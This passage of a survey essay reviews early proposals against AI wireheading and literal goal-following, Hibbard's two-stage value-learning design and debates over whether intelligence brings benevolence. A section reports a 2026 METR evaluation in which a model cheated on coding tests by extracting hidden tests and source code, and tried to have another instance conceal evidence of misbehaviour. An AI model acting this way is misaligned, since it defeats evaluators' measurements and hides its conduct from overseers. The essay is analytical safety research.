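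Some defences come from outside the machine. Societies restrain drug use and gambling through law, religion and counselling, but Yampolskiy did not expect rules and regulations to work well on machines. He had more hope for a network of connected machines, in which one that did not receive the false reward could detect and correct another that did. Competition might help too, because machines that wirehead would stagnate while others improved. He expected competition to work only up to about the human level, because a superintelligent machine would probably have no rivals.

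Two other proposals change what the machine values. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that starts with a large pool of possible utility functions and gives more weight to those that best fit its observations. Yampolskiy worried that it might learn to value the wrong thing. Hibbard proposed defining utility over a model of the world, so that the machine can distinguish its goal from the measure of that goal. Yampolskiy agreed with the aim but wrote that it was "not obvious" how to achieve it.

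### Would a rational machine refuse?

The last defence relies on the machine's foresight. Omohundro imagined a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it will win, with a counter in memory to keep track. The machine could increase the counter without winning, but if it correctly represents what winning a game is, it will foresee that a version of itself that did this would not win more games, so it will reject the change. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want to kill people now. Yampolskiy reports that a consensus had formed around this view.

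Brian Tomasik (2014), an essayist outside the core network, suggested that whether an agent wireheads depends on when it evaluates an act. An agent that scores the act afterwards can choose to rewrite its utility function to give the highest possible score, while one that scores it beforehand rejects the rewrite, as Hibbard's agents do. Tomasik thought that agents that score acts beforehand would mostly avoid wireheading, though they might still do it by mistake. He called the argument speculative and added that he had heard of actual AI systems that wireheaded themselves.

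Yampolskiy's main reply is also that machines make mistakes. No machine can predict the future perfectly, and a real Gandhi who found a pill would not know what it did. Even a machine that judged the consequences of changing its reward function with 99 per cent accuracy, far better than any person could, would get one decision in a hundred wrong. Since a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions a second, he argues, it would go astray as soon as someone switched it on.

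In the argument, every decision counts as a decision about self-modification. But a machine could make trillions of ordinary decisions a second and change its reward function once a year, or never. It could also refuse any change it did not understand and check each change several times. If three independent checks each missed a bad change one time in a hundred, all three would miss it one time in a million, although checks that a machine runs on itself are unlikely to be fully independent.

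A weaker version of the argument still holds, because a small constant risk at each change adds up over many changes. Yampolskiy had earlier demanded a proof of safety at every redesign because of this compounding risk.

Yampolskiy and Hibbard were therefore largely answering different questions. Hibbard's argument assumed an accurate model, and Yampolskiy doubted that any model would be accurate enough. Hibbard argued that an agent with a bad model would fail in simpler ways first, but most simple failures are visible, and the agent can learn from them. An agent that has corrupted its own reward function has no reason to undo the damage, because it still registers success. Even a rare mistake of this kind can be permanent, and this supports Yampolskiy's worry better than his arithmetic does.

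His other arguments are weaker. He suggests that a machine that fully understood its design might conclude that its real purpose is to fulfil goals in general, and then choose easy ones. He gives no reason why it would care about that purpose. Judged by its present goals, switching to easy ones would be as bad as the chess machine's false counter.

Yampolskiy also asks why intelligent people wirehead, and answers that people have no explicit reward function and acquire their goals more or less arbitrarily. He thinks people with a great cause, such as Gandhi or Mother Teresa, are less likely to use drugs, and that someone who would not give up a goal for anything is "essentially wirehead proof". He offers little evidence for this. If it is true, it supports Hibbard, because an explicit utility function is as firm a commitment as a machine could have and should protect the machine at least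 as well as a cause protects a person.

### Literal goals

A machine that never wireheads may still carry out an order in a way nobody wanted, which Nick Bostrom called "perverse instantiation". Yampolskiy's example is an order to make all people happy. A machine could satisfy it by killing everyone, since no unhappy people would remain, by lobotomising everyone, or by giving everyone a daily cocktail of drugs. If it had noticed that happy people smile, it might surgically fix smiles on their faces.

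One response is to word the order more carefully. Volunteers on the Open-Source Wish Project, an internet forum, tried to write wishes that no genie could misinterpret. Their wish for immortality specifies the user's rate of healing, the longest permissible illness and the phrase that restores youth, and defines "year" and "day" by an international standard. Readers still came up with a long list of corrections. Yampolskiy proposed going further by developing an unambiguous language, perhaps starting from logical languages such as Loglan and Lojban. This language would have to describe states of the universe precisely, perhaps down to individual particles.

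Yampolskiy recognised that this would help only with a machine that follows instructions literally and means no harm. A hostile machine could choose whichever way of satisfying the wording its user would like least, while a benevolent machine with common sense would not need the wording. He also thought the chance of a critical error grows as the wish becomes longer and more formal.

Even a perfectly precise language would not have closed the loophole that Eurisko's fleets exploited, because the tournament's rules about crew losses were already unambiguous. An order can be precise and still leave out something its author cares about. Yampolskiy concluded that the answer seems to require machines with human-like common sense, and he noted that a machine might be superintelligent without it.

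### The quality of the survey

The paper contains no theorems, experiments or formal definitions, and many of its ideas come from outside academic publishing. Yampolskiy cites three of Tyler's essays, posts and a wiki page from LessWrong, a message to a mailing list on general intelligence, a blog comment and a website about storytelling conventions. He cites one of Tyler's essays for the claim that researchers had reached a consensus, but then quotes Dewey, Hibbard, Omohundro and others who held the view.

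Much of the discussion of the problem took place on such sites, so a survey of journals alone would have missed it. The paper gathered scattered proposals and recorded an objection to each, often in a sentence or two, which makes it a better guide to what people were suggesting than to whether the suggestions work.

The lack of definitions is a more serious problem. Yampolskiy treats "reward function" and "utility function" as synonyms, but Hibbard's proposal depends on the difference between a signal that the agent receives and a value that it computes from its model of the world. He also misdescribes Ring and Orseau's results, saying that a reinforcement-learning agent will use the delusion box to modify its code, when the box changes the agent's observations, not its code. And although he aims for a comprehensive list of defences, he omits their one positive finding, that a knowledge-seeking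 agent has no lasting use for the box.

### Cheating by a 2026 model

Yampolskiy wrote that machine examples of wireheading are very rare, which is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same paper that the simple reinforcement-learning agents of the day "do wirehead". The claim that they are rare is certainly out of date if wireheading includes the kind of cheating in his human examples.

In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR uses the results to estimate a 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

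METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts.

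| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts does not give a fair middle value, because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

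OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says this did not change its conclusions, and OpenAI's review is unlikely to have exaggerated such an unflattering finding. METR also believes that how prompts and tasks are worded can affect how often a model cheats, so the result does not describe a fixed trait of the model.

In both of METR's examples, the model obtained information it was not supposed to have, like the student who gets hold of the answers, and the scoring then worked as METR had built it. The score was also not a reward in Ring and Orseau's sense, because METR was measuring the model, not training it. The post is therefore strong evidence that capable systems exploit flawed tests, as Eurisko exploited the rules of *Traveller*, but not that they tamper with their own rewards, as H59 did with the records that determined its worth.

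The result still bears on two of the defences. METR had hidden the tests and the answers, much as Yampolskiy's first defence would hide the reward function, and the model found them. Yampolskiy thought hiding would work until machines became superintelligent, but METR did not believe this model was far ahead of its competitors. His hope that connected machines would police one another also looks doubtful, because in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

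Yampolskiy also drew on his own field, behavioural biometrics. He proposed profiling the normal behaviour of machines to detect changes in their goals, whether the machine or someone else had caused them. The owners of a military robot, for example, would need to notice if its goals had changed because an enemy had infected it with a virus, or captured and rewired it. Profiling can work only while a corrupted machine behaves differently from a sound one. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since it meant that OpenAI's monitoring could catch it. METR wrote that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they could have learned to evade detection.

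## Hibbard's two-stage design for learning human values

Yampolskiy's machine that fixes smiles on people's faces closely resembles one that Eliezer Yudkowsky described years earlier when he attacked Bill Hibbard's first proposal for safe AI. Hibbard rejected the attack at the time but later accepted part of it, and the agent he designed in 2012 gets its values from a different source.

### Smiling faces

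In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) proposed that engineers give intelligent machines emotions instead of laws. He thought laws are always ambiguous and worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce those machines' behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it.

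Hibbard himself saw that a machine maximising average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, since each death would raise the average. He preferred the model of a mother, who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed.

Yudkowsky pointed out another danger in May 2003 on the mailing list SL4. He wrote that Hibbard's machine could meet its goal with a happiness drug or with quintillions of tiny mannequins. The design would seem to work as long as the machine was too weak to replace people.

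Hibbard (2003) answered the next day that this described a reflex, not an intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life, food, freedom and friends, and would try to promote people's happiness in the long term. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with "a doll and a tape recording".

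Hibbard values his wife's voice because he can tell from it how she is, so a recording of it is worthless to him. This example counts against his 2001 design, in which people's expressions themselves reinforce the machine. His later model-based utility functions distinguish between an expression and what it indicates about the person.

Yudkowsky (2008) repeated the objection in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A draft he circulated in 2006 quoted Hibbard's column and asked whether such a machine would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in an email that he had singled out Hibbard because he wanted to quote a peer-reviewed AI journal. However, Hibbard had written the passage for a column in a computer graphics periodical, as a summary of a draft book.

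The chapter also told a story about the US Army in which researchers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network passed all their tests but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it. They had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. In *Magical Categories*, a blog post about the dispute, Yudkowsky admits that he never found the story's original source and that it may not be true.

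### Telling apart and classifying

In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which tiny pictures would not fool. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page responding to the chapter, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to distinguish a smiley face from a human face.

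Yudkowsky (2006) replied that being able to distinguish two things does not settle how to classify them. Any machine can tell an image of a molecular smiley face from one of a smiling person. Whether both belong in the category "smile" depends on what its trainers intended, and their examples show only part of that. If the positive examples are smiling people and the negative examples are dogs, cats and boats, a category that includes smiley faces fits the training set as well as one that excludes them.

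A very large number of categories can fit the same set of examples. Suppose an image has only four pixels, each black or white. There are then 16 possible images and 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. After a teacher correctly labels ten of the images, 64 of those ways still agree with every label. For real images the number is vastly larger, and the machine's built-in bias toward some categories over others determines which one it learns.

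In his last message, Hibbard (2006) relied on human consensus. He argued that people agree about classifications well enough to understand one another, and agree almost unanimously that a smiley face is not a human. A sufficiently intelligent machine that was reinforced for agreeing with people would therefore learn to classify as they do.

The charge of contradiction fails against the 2001 design, in which fairly simple machines learned to recognise human happiness and engineers then froze what they had learned. A superintelligence with those frozen values could know that a molecular picture is not a person and still be reinforced by it. Hibbard had dropped the freezing in a 2004 paper, in which the machine keeps relearning how to recognise people and their happiness. Its learning is reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognises. Hibbard now rejected hard-wiring, and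 said he would intervene if anybody tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper.

Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two versions. He argued in *Magical Categories* that the revised machine would mass-produce whatever it counted as programmers expressing agreement. He also argued that even if the machine's idea of a smile matched Hibbard's exactly, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles as soon as it had the power.

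Hibbard eventually accepted this second objection, conceding in his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the 2001 proposal might lead machines to alter people so that they express more happiness. He credits the general problem to Hutter and Dewey and doesn't mention Yudkowsky's version in that passage.

In the 2006 exchange, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of his idea, in which the machine would model every human being, count the dead as maximally unhappy, combine people's happiness without rewarding a change in their number, and give unhappiness extra weight. Yudkowsky called this "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and kept the 2001 quotation, but promised a footnote on Hibbard's newer ideas. All four features reappear in the 2012 design or in the book.

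### Learning values before acting

By 2012 Hibbard had stopped trying to specify what a machine should value. He started from Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which surveyed the psychological evidence and found that people cannot accurately write down their own values. In one experiment, men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many of the men then explained why they had preferred the photograph they were holding.

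In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, his paper for AGI-12, Hibbard compared learning human values to machine translation. Programs that follow rules written by linguists translate less accurately than programs that learn statistically from large samples of real language. A program might likewise learn human values from a large record of what people say and do. But this approach is circular, because an AI must be powerful to learn human values accurately, and a powerful AI is safe only if it already has them.

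Hibbard's solution divides the work between two agents. A modelling agent studies a recorded history of the world and reports the program that best explains it. The program includes a model of each person. An acting agent then uses this program to predict the results of its actions and what people would think of them.

The record has to contain actions, or the program would not show how the world responds to an agent. But the modelling agent must not act, so Hibbard has many surrogates act instead. These are AI agents of human ability that talk with people while the modelling agent observes. They are independent of the modelling agent and of one another. In the book, each surrogate talks with only one person, so that none can build a model of society as a whole.

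### What the two propositions prove

Hibbard's first proposition is that a computer can find the most probable program in a finite number of steps. As in his earlier work, a program's score is the probability that it would produce the recorded history, multiplied by a weight that favours short programs. Here each extra bit divides the weight by four, so a program of *n* bits has a weight of 4⁻ⁿ, and the weights of all bit strings add up to 1. If each extra bit only halved the weight, the 2ⁿ strings of each length *n* would have a combined weight of 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite.

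The proof uses a program that is just a table of the recorded observations in order. The table produces the history with certainty, so if it is *n* bits long, its score is 4⁻ⁿ. A longer program has a smaller weight, and since no probability exceeds 1, its score is lower than the table's. The best program therefore has at most *n* bits, and a computer can try all the programs of that length or shorter because there are finitely many. The method also requires the programs to have finite memory, so that a computer can always work out what they would do.

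If the table is 20 bits long, there are about two million programs to try. At 300 bits, there are more programs than atoms in the observable universe, and a record of human society would be far longer. The proposition shows that the model is well defined and computable in principle. Hibbard asked for practical versions of his definitions.

The second proposition is that the modelling agent will report its program accurately and take no other, unintended action. Hibbard treats the score as the agent's utility function and the report as its only action. The score depends only on the program and the history, which was complete before the agent began to calculate. The report cannot change the history, so the agent can get the highest score only by finding and reporting the best program. The history may well contain evidence of what people intend to do with the report, but the agent makes no predictions,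 so it cannot choose a report for its effects.

The proof is sound, though it does little more than spell out the definition. Hibbard removed prediction and planning from the agent, and an agent without them can't scheme. He says the result may seem obvious. But it does distinguish the modelling agent, which has no use for influence, from the confined AI that Yampolskiy wanted to question, which might choose its answers to influence the people who read them.

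The guarantee covers only the ideal search, not the systems that would have to replace it. An approximate learner could not try every program, so it would have to decide which ones to try and how to allocate its computing time. If it made these decisions by predicting their results, it would have the ability that the proof excludes, and perhaps a reason to obtain more computers. The proposition also doesn't cover how people use the report. A program that predicts how everyone will behave would be useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate them.

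A bigger gap is that Hibbard assumes the surrogates are safe, although they have human-level ability and act among people. Nobody knew how to build a safe agent of this kind, so the design is still circular, though the problem is smaller because an agent of human ability is easier to watch and stop than a superintelligence. Keeping the surrogates apart also helps less than it seems to, because a person can tell a surrogate a great deal about society, and thousands of copies of one design may make the same mistake without communicating.

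Yudkowsky's warning about a change of context also applies here. The record shows how people and things respond to agents of human ability, but the acting agent may do things that no surrogate tried. Many programs could fit the record but predict different results for those actions. Hibbard's design chooses among them by favoring short programs, but this does not guarantee that the chosen program is right where the acting agent is most powerful.

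### Asking models of people

The acting agent evaluates a possible future by asking the model of each person, in ordinary language, to rate it between 0 and 1, and then averaging the ratings. The designers don't have to understand how the models work internally, because the agent questions them through the same channel that the surrogates used to talk with people. The models can also rate huge numbers of futures that the real people would never have thought of when they wrote down their values. For young children, the book suggests asking the models of their parents or guardians.

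In the simplest version, a model of each person as they would be in the future rates that future. This would encourage the agent to change people. Suppose that better housing would lead someone to rate their life at 0.7, and brain surgery would make them rate any life at 1. The agent would choose the surgery. Hibbard therefore uses a model of each person as they are now to rate the future. The present person might give the housing 0.7 and the surgery 0.1, so the agent would build the housing. It can't improve its score by changing what people will want, because its actions can't change the present values that determine the ratings.

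The agent runs two connected copies of the model. One is set in the present and contains the person judging, and the other has reached the end of the possible future. The person in the present copy explores the future copy through an interactive simulation with sight and sound, then gives a rating. In the book, Hibbard describes this as a utility function with three arguments, one of which is the time from which people judge.

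The design handles the smiley-face problem better than Hibbard's earlier proposals. The machine no longer needs a category of smiles or happiness. It shows a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces to a modelled person, who would presumably rate it near 0.

But the agent still influences what the judges see. A future could look pleasant during a short visit but have faults that the visitor doesn't see. It could also contain something that sways visitors, such as a speech so persuasive that the modelled person gives a rating of 1. An agent searching for highly rated futures would tend to find ones like these, for the same reason that Ring and Orseau's agents find the delusion box. Hibbard admits a milder form of the problem, that people visualise the future instead of living in it.

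He also removes the agent's incentive to create people who are easy to please, by averaging ratings over a fixed list of the people alive when the acting agent starts work. In the book, people who die stay on the list with a rating of 0. Suppose three people give ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, an average of 0.6. If killing the third person removed them from the list, the average would rise to 0.85. Because they stay on it with a rating of 0, the average falls to about 0.57.

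### Helping the worst off

Hibbard does not use the plain average. He first applies a function *f* to each rating, which rises steeply at low ratings and more gently at high ones, so that the agent gains more by helping people who are badly off. He names no particular function, but the square root is a simple example:

| Change in one person's rating | Gain in the rating | Gain after taking the square root |
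|---|---|---|
| 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Both people gain the same amount by their own ratings, but the agent gives almost three times as much credit for helping the unhappier one. It would let the happier person fall from 0.64 to just above 0.36 to raise the unhappier one from 0.04 to 0.16. At 0.36, the two changes would cancel out exactly.

In the book, Hibbard relates this function to the philosopher John Rawls's principle that economic inequalities should benefit the least well-off. If the agent applied this principle strictly, it would maximise the lowest rating. Hibbard thought this politically unrealistic, since no society helps only its least contented member. It would also fail if one person rated every future at 0, because the lowest rating would then always be 0 and the agent would have no reason to prefer any action. His function is a compromise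 between the lowest rating and the average, and he compares it to progressive taxation.

But the ratings are people's own judgements, and some people are gloomier than others. Hibbard limits every rating to the range from 0 to 1 and likens this to "one person, one vote". With the square root, someone whose ratings run from 0.04 to 0.16 has as much influence on the agent as someone whose ratings run from 0.64 to 1. A pessimist would have three times as much influence per point as a contented person, even if the pessimist's life was no worse.

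Hibbard offers no proof that the acting agent avoids every unintended behaviour, but he does claim that it will not cause human extinction as a side effect, since every sane person would rate extinction close to 0. That rules out an action sure to cause extinction, but the agent maximises an average over possible outcomes. If the present is worth 0.6 and a new technology has a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 0.95 and a 10 per cent chance of extinction, the gamble is worth about 0.86. The agent would accept it, with or without the square root. People might refuse such a gamble, but the design uses only their ratings of outcomes, and no outcome can score lower than 0.

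Hibbard makes a similar claim about anything a large majority would abhor. A small minority has less protection, because small gains for many people can outweigh a disaster for a few, a problem he discusses in the book. His design relies on the general population more than on any set of rules, though he acknowledges that the Nazis came to power in a democracy.

### People who change

In the 2012 paper, Hibbard considers whether the acting agent should keep updating its list of people and relearning their values, without fully settling the question. In the book, he says it must. He thought it would be a catastrophe if machines ran the world by outdated values, and asked whether anyone would want to live now under the prejudices of past centuries. The people already on the list would decide by consensus who else counts as human.

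These updates are part of the agent's definition, and the agent does not choose them to raise its utility, so Hibbard's proof that agents keep their goals doesn't apply. This leaves the agent with a motive to delete the updates, the problem the two-stage design was supposed to prevent. The book's later chapters turn to agents that also model themselves, and add a third stage to the design. In those chapters, Hibbard proposes estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it, because he thinks it difficult to prove that an AI system is ethical.

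The book also treats the design as a political proposal. Hibbard calls it "collectivist and intrusive" and contrary to his own somewhat libertarian instincts, but he feared that competing AI systems would endanger people. He suggests a contract in which people let the machine model them, and in return it represents their values. In practice, people would find it hard to refuse, because the values of anyone left off the list would not count. The 2015 edition lists MIRI as his second affiliation, alongside the University of Wisconsin, so by then Hibbard was less of an outsider than when he wrote the paper.

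### The comparison with Stuart Russell

In 2019 Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, published *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping machines beneficial to people. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, compared the book with his own 2012 paper and took their agreement as "a form of vindication".

| Russell's idea | Hibbard's 2012 design | Agreement |
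|---|---|---|
| The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences | The agent maximises the combined ratings of modelled people | Close |
| The machine is uncertain at first about what the preferences are | The acting agent starts only after the modelling stage, and then relies on one model | Partial |
| Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences | The modelling agent learns from recorded interactions with people | Close |
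| A machine could learn a separate preference model for each of billions of people | The program contains a model of each person | Close |
| People could watch films of possible lives and say which they prefer | Models of people explore interactive simulations and rate them | Close, but Hibbard asks models instead of people |
| The machine should give some probability to every logically possible preference | Every program gets some weight, but the agent keeps only the most probable one | Weak |

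Hibbard claims agreement on the last point because his agent uses Bayesian logic. But the design discards every program except the most probable one. Suppose one program has a probability of 51 per cent and implies that people would rate a drastic action at 0.9, while another has 49 per cent and implies a rating of 0. Both imply a rating of 0.6 for a cautious action. Hibbard's agent relies on the first program and takes the drastic action. An agent that kept both programs would value the drastic action at about 0.46 and choose the cautious one.

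The core of Russell's proposal is that a machine that remains unsure what people want has a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off. Hibbard's acting agent is uncertain about how events will turn out and about the hidden state of the world, but not about which model of people is correct. It relearns the model regularly, but this gives it no reason to be careful between updates.

Hibbard and Russell also both worry about machines that might change the size of the population. Russell warns against using AI to engineer people's preferences. Hibbard agreed, and added that it would be interesting to know how present people would rate futures in which their own values had changed. His 2012 agent would act on those ratings.

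Hibbard acknowledged that failing to cite research on inverse reinforcement learning was a weakness of his paper. These methods infer what someone is trying to achieve from how they act, and Russell had helped to found the field more than ten years before the paper appeared. They would have strengthened the design where it is vaguest, because Hibbard assumes that a program that predicts all of a person's behaviour will also give honest and considered ratings when asked. A perfect model of a person would reproduce that person's lies, moods and mistakes, including their readiness to give reasons for choices they never made.

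## Whether intelligence brings benevolence or erodes it

In Hibbard's design, a machine treats people well because its designers built its utility function from people's own judgements. Other outsiders thought that intelligence itself would affect how a machine behaved towards people. Mark Waser expected an intelligent machine to see that cooperation is in its interest. Richard Loosemore argued that a truly intelligent machine would notice when an instruction had gone wrong. Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov made a narrower claim, that a machine able to model other minds could adopt their values. Roman Yampolskiy feared instead that an intelligent machine would reason itself out of its concern for people.

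The core network answered such arguments with the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm use "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, which they prefer to call optimisation power. On that definition the thesis is close to a truism, since being good at achieving goals does not determine which goals one has.

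Muehlhauser and Helm also argued that people resist the thesis because they like intelligence and so assume that it comes with other good qualities, such as honesty. Even AI researchers do this. J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines may turn out more moral than people, partly because criminality in humans falls as IQ rises. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human minds and societies that might explain the correlation.

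One example shows how the outsiders' positions differ. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* in 2012 that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on "an intravenous dopamine drip". Suppose a machine's utility is the average pleasure people feel, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can reach 0.6 by working with people on better housing and medicine, or 1 by forcing the drip on everyone. Almost nobody wants the drip, and people will switch the machine off if they can do so in time, which gives it 0.

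### Waser's case for cooperation

In *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines*, Waser (2010) proposed a hierarchy of motives modelled on those of humans and other animals. At the top is one abstract goal that never changes and is "optimal for all", including the machines. At the bottom are reflexes comparable to sensations and emotions, which should keep the machine's behaviour roughly correct even when the machine is immature, mistaken, faulty or sabotaged. Waser later presented a paper at AGI-11 on what he called rational universal benevolence.

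Waser set out three goals in the LessWrong post *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*. An agent should not be selfish, should not be short-sighted or over-optimise, and should maximise the fulfilment of all conscious and willed goals. In doing so, it should give equal weight to the number and diversity of those goals, and to its own goals and everyone else's.

The argument for these goals starts with an agent pursuing whatever it wants, which other agents can help or hinder. A community does best when its members behave ethically, so a rational community punishes those who don't, if only by withholding help. The agent should therefore be ethical to "obtain assistance, prevent interference, and most effectively achieve my goals". Waser added that evolution and history show that cooperation is stable but submitting to avoidable slavery is not. He also thought that Yudkowsky's proposal, roughly to give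 a machine the goals humanity would have if people knew more and thought more clearly, would lead to the same result.

The argument works for the drip machine as long as people can fight back. If the machine has a 30 per cent chance of forcing the drip on everyone, the attempt is worth 0.3 and cooperation is worth twice as much. So the machine will build houses even though it doesn't care about anyone's wishes for their own sake.

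In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), Joshua Fox (later Yampolskiy's co-author) and Carl Shulman addressed this kind of reasoning in general. They considered three ways in which greater intelligence might make an agent kinder. The agent might find kindness useful, acquire a lasting kind disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that each is either insufficient or unlikely to arise in a highly intelligent AI unless people deliberately design for it.

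Fox had also given a talk on the subject, and *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) reports the part that applies most directly to Waser. Kindness adopted because it is useful depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward, and people may not be able to do any of these to a superintelligence. In the example, forcing the drip on everyone becomes the better choice once the chance of success passes 60 per cent. A machine with a 95 per cent chance would therefore use force, by the same calculation that made it cooperate when it was weak.

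Waser and Fox therefore agree about the mechanism but disagree about the circumstances. Waser's community needs members strong enough to punish a defector, which is plausible if many machines of similar ability develop together but implausible if one becomes far more capable than the others.

Waser's design is stronger than the argument he gave for it, because an unchanging goal at the top of the hierarchy would remain after cooperation stopped benefiting the machine. His third goal would also rule out the drip, which almost nobody wants. But the machine would then be benevolent because engineers made it so, as Fox and Shulman said they would have to. The third goal also has a problem, because a machine could fulfil an enormous number of diverse goals by creating trillions of simple minds, each with a different and easily satisfied wish. Waser's second goal presumably forbids such excess,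 but since the third requires maximising, the machine would need to know where maximising becomes over-optimising.

### Potapov and Rodionov's empathic agent

Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, did not expect benevolence to follow from intelligence. They wanted to give AIXI a way to learn values from others. In their view, rewards cannot be the agent's final goal, because an agent that maximises rewards will seize the channel that delivers them. They held that the agent should instead value states of the world, and that rewards should serve only to start the learning of values.

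AIXI has no place for such values. It explains its history by whole programs, and nothing in an arbitrary program need correspond to a person or to a situation that designers could mark as good. Potapov and Rodionov therefore restrict the form of the explanation. In slightly simplified notation, a model of the world becomes

q = (q_env; p₁, h₁; …; p_N, h_N)

where each *p* is the program of another agent, each *h* is that agent's own interaction history, and *q*_env is whatever remains of the world when the agents are taken out. With *N* at 0 this is ordinary AIXI, so the agent loses no generality. Worlds that do contain other minds become shorter to describe and easier to learn, and Potapov and Rodionov call this built-in preference an "ethical bias". The agent can then read off what the others are pursuing and pursue it too.

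They tested parts of the idea in small artificial worlds. In the first test, an agent moves from a single starting state through ten levels of five states each and back to the start. Every move earns a random ordinary reward between 0 and 1. One of the five states on the last level is dangerous, and leaving it brings a "social" reward of −100. After a training period, the experimenters changed all the ordinary rewards at random. One agent kept receiving the social reward. The other two stopped receiving it, but one of them had stored the values it had learned and added them to its later rewards.

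| World | Social reward continues | Social reward stops | Social reward stops, agent keeps stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.48 (2.1%) | 0.0 (30.2%) | 0.43 (2.1%) |
| Random | 0.073 (9.2%) | −1.14 (78.4%) | 0.076 (8.9%) |
| Random, more regular | 0.16 (3.1%) | −0.85 (60.0%) | 0.17 (2.1%) |

Each cell gives the average reward per action, social penalties included, and the frequency of the dangerous state. The percentages cannot be shares of all actions, because an agent penalised on 2.1 per cent of its moves would average below −1. They are still good enough to compare the agents, and the third agent does about as well as the first.

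Potapov and Rodionov call the result "expectable", and it is, because the danger stays where it was during training and the agent only has to remember it. The experiment did not test the harder part of their proposal, in which the agent builds increasingly general descriptions of the world and carries its values up from one level to the next. They compare that process to bringing up a child and concede that they cannot prove it safe.

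In another test, Potapov and Rodionov examined whether an agent could detect the presence of a second agent. A model that includes a second agent takes more bits to write down but predicts each step better. If the second agent added 2,000 bits to the model and saved half a bit per step, for example, the larger model would give the shorter total description after 4,000 steps. In both a deterministic and a random world, the two-agent model eventually gave a much shorter description. But the researchers supplied both models, so the agent did not have to find them. They also did not compare the true model with ones that got the other agent's values wrong.

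In the last test, the empathic agent had to discover what the other agent wanted. It repeated one action in a given state for some time, counted how often the state recurred, and then did the same with a different action. If the other agent returned to the state more often after the first action, the empathic agent inferred that the other liked that action. The other agent ended up with almost as much reward as when the empathic agent received the other's rewards directly.

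Counting returns would go badly wrong in the drip example. People would avoid the drip beforehand, but anyone connected to it would stay connected. Connecting people would therefore produce the most reliable returns, and the machine would conclude that they want it. The method detects whatever keeps people coming back, including casinos.

Muehlhauser and Helm had already described a related danger. A machine that maximises the satisfaction of human desires would probably do best by changing the desires. Each person's preferences are partly incoherent and often conflict with other people's, so rewiring everyone to want nothing more than to lie on the ground would be easier than satisfying them. They quote Chalmers, who warned of an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values". Hibbard had dealt with this by letting people as they are now judge the future. The formula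 for the empathic agent has no comparable safeguard, because it does not specify the time at which other people's values count.

Potapov and Rodionov objected to Hibbard's design on other grounds. They thought an agent's life could not be divided into a learning stage and an acting stage, because new people with unknown values are always being born. They also thought the division unnecessary, because an infant machine lacks the world model it would need to form dangerous plans, so its values and abilities can mature together. This is a reasonable hope, but nothing in their equations ensures it. A machine could learn to deceive people before it learned to care about them, which is the situation Hibbard wanted to avoid.

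They end with questions they could not answer. They did not know how to combine the values of different agents or what should count as an agent. If the simplest description of the universe treats it as an agent, their machine will adopt the universe's goals, and they ask whether that would be safe.

### Loosemore's incoherent machine

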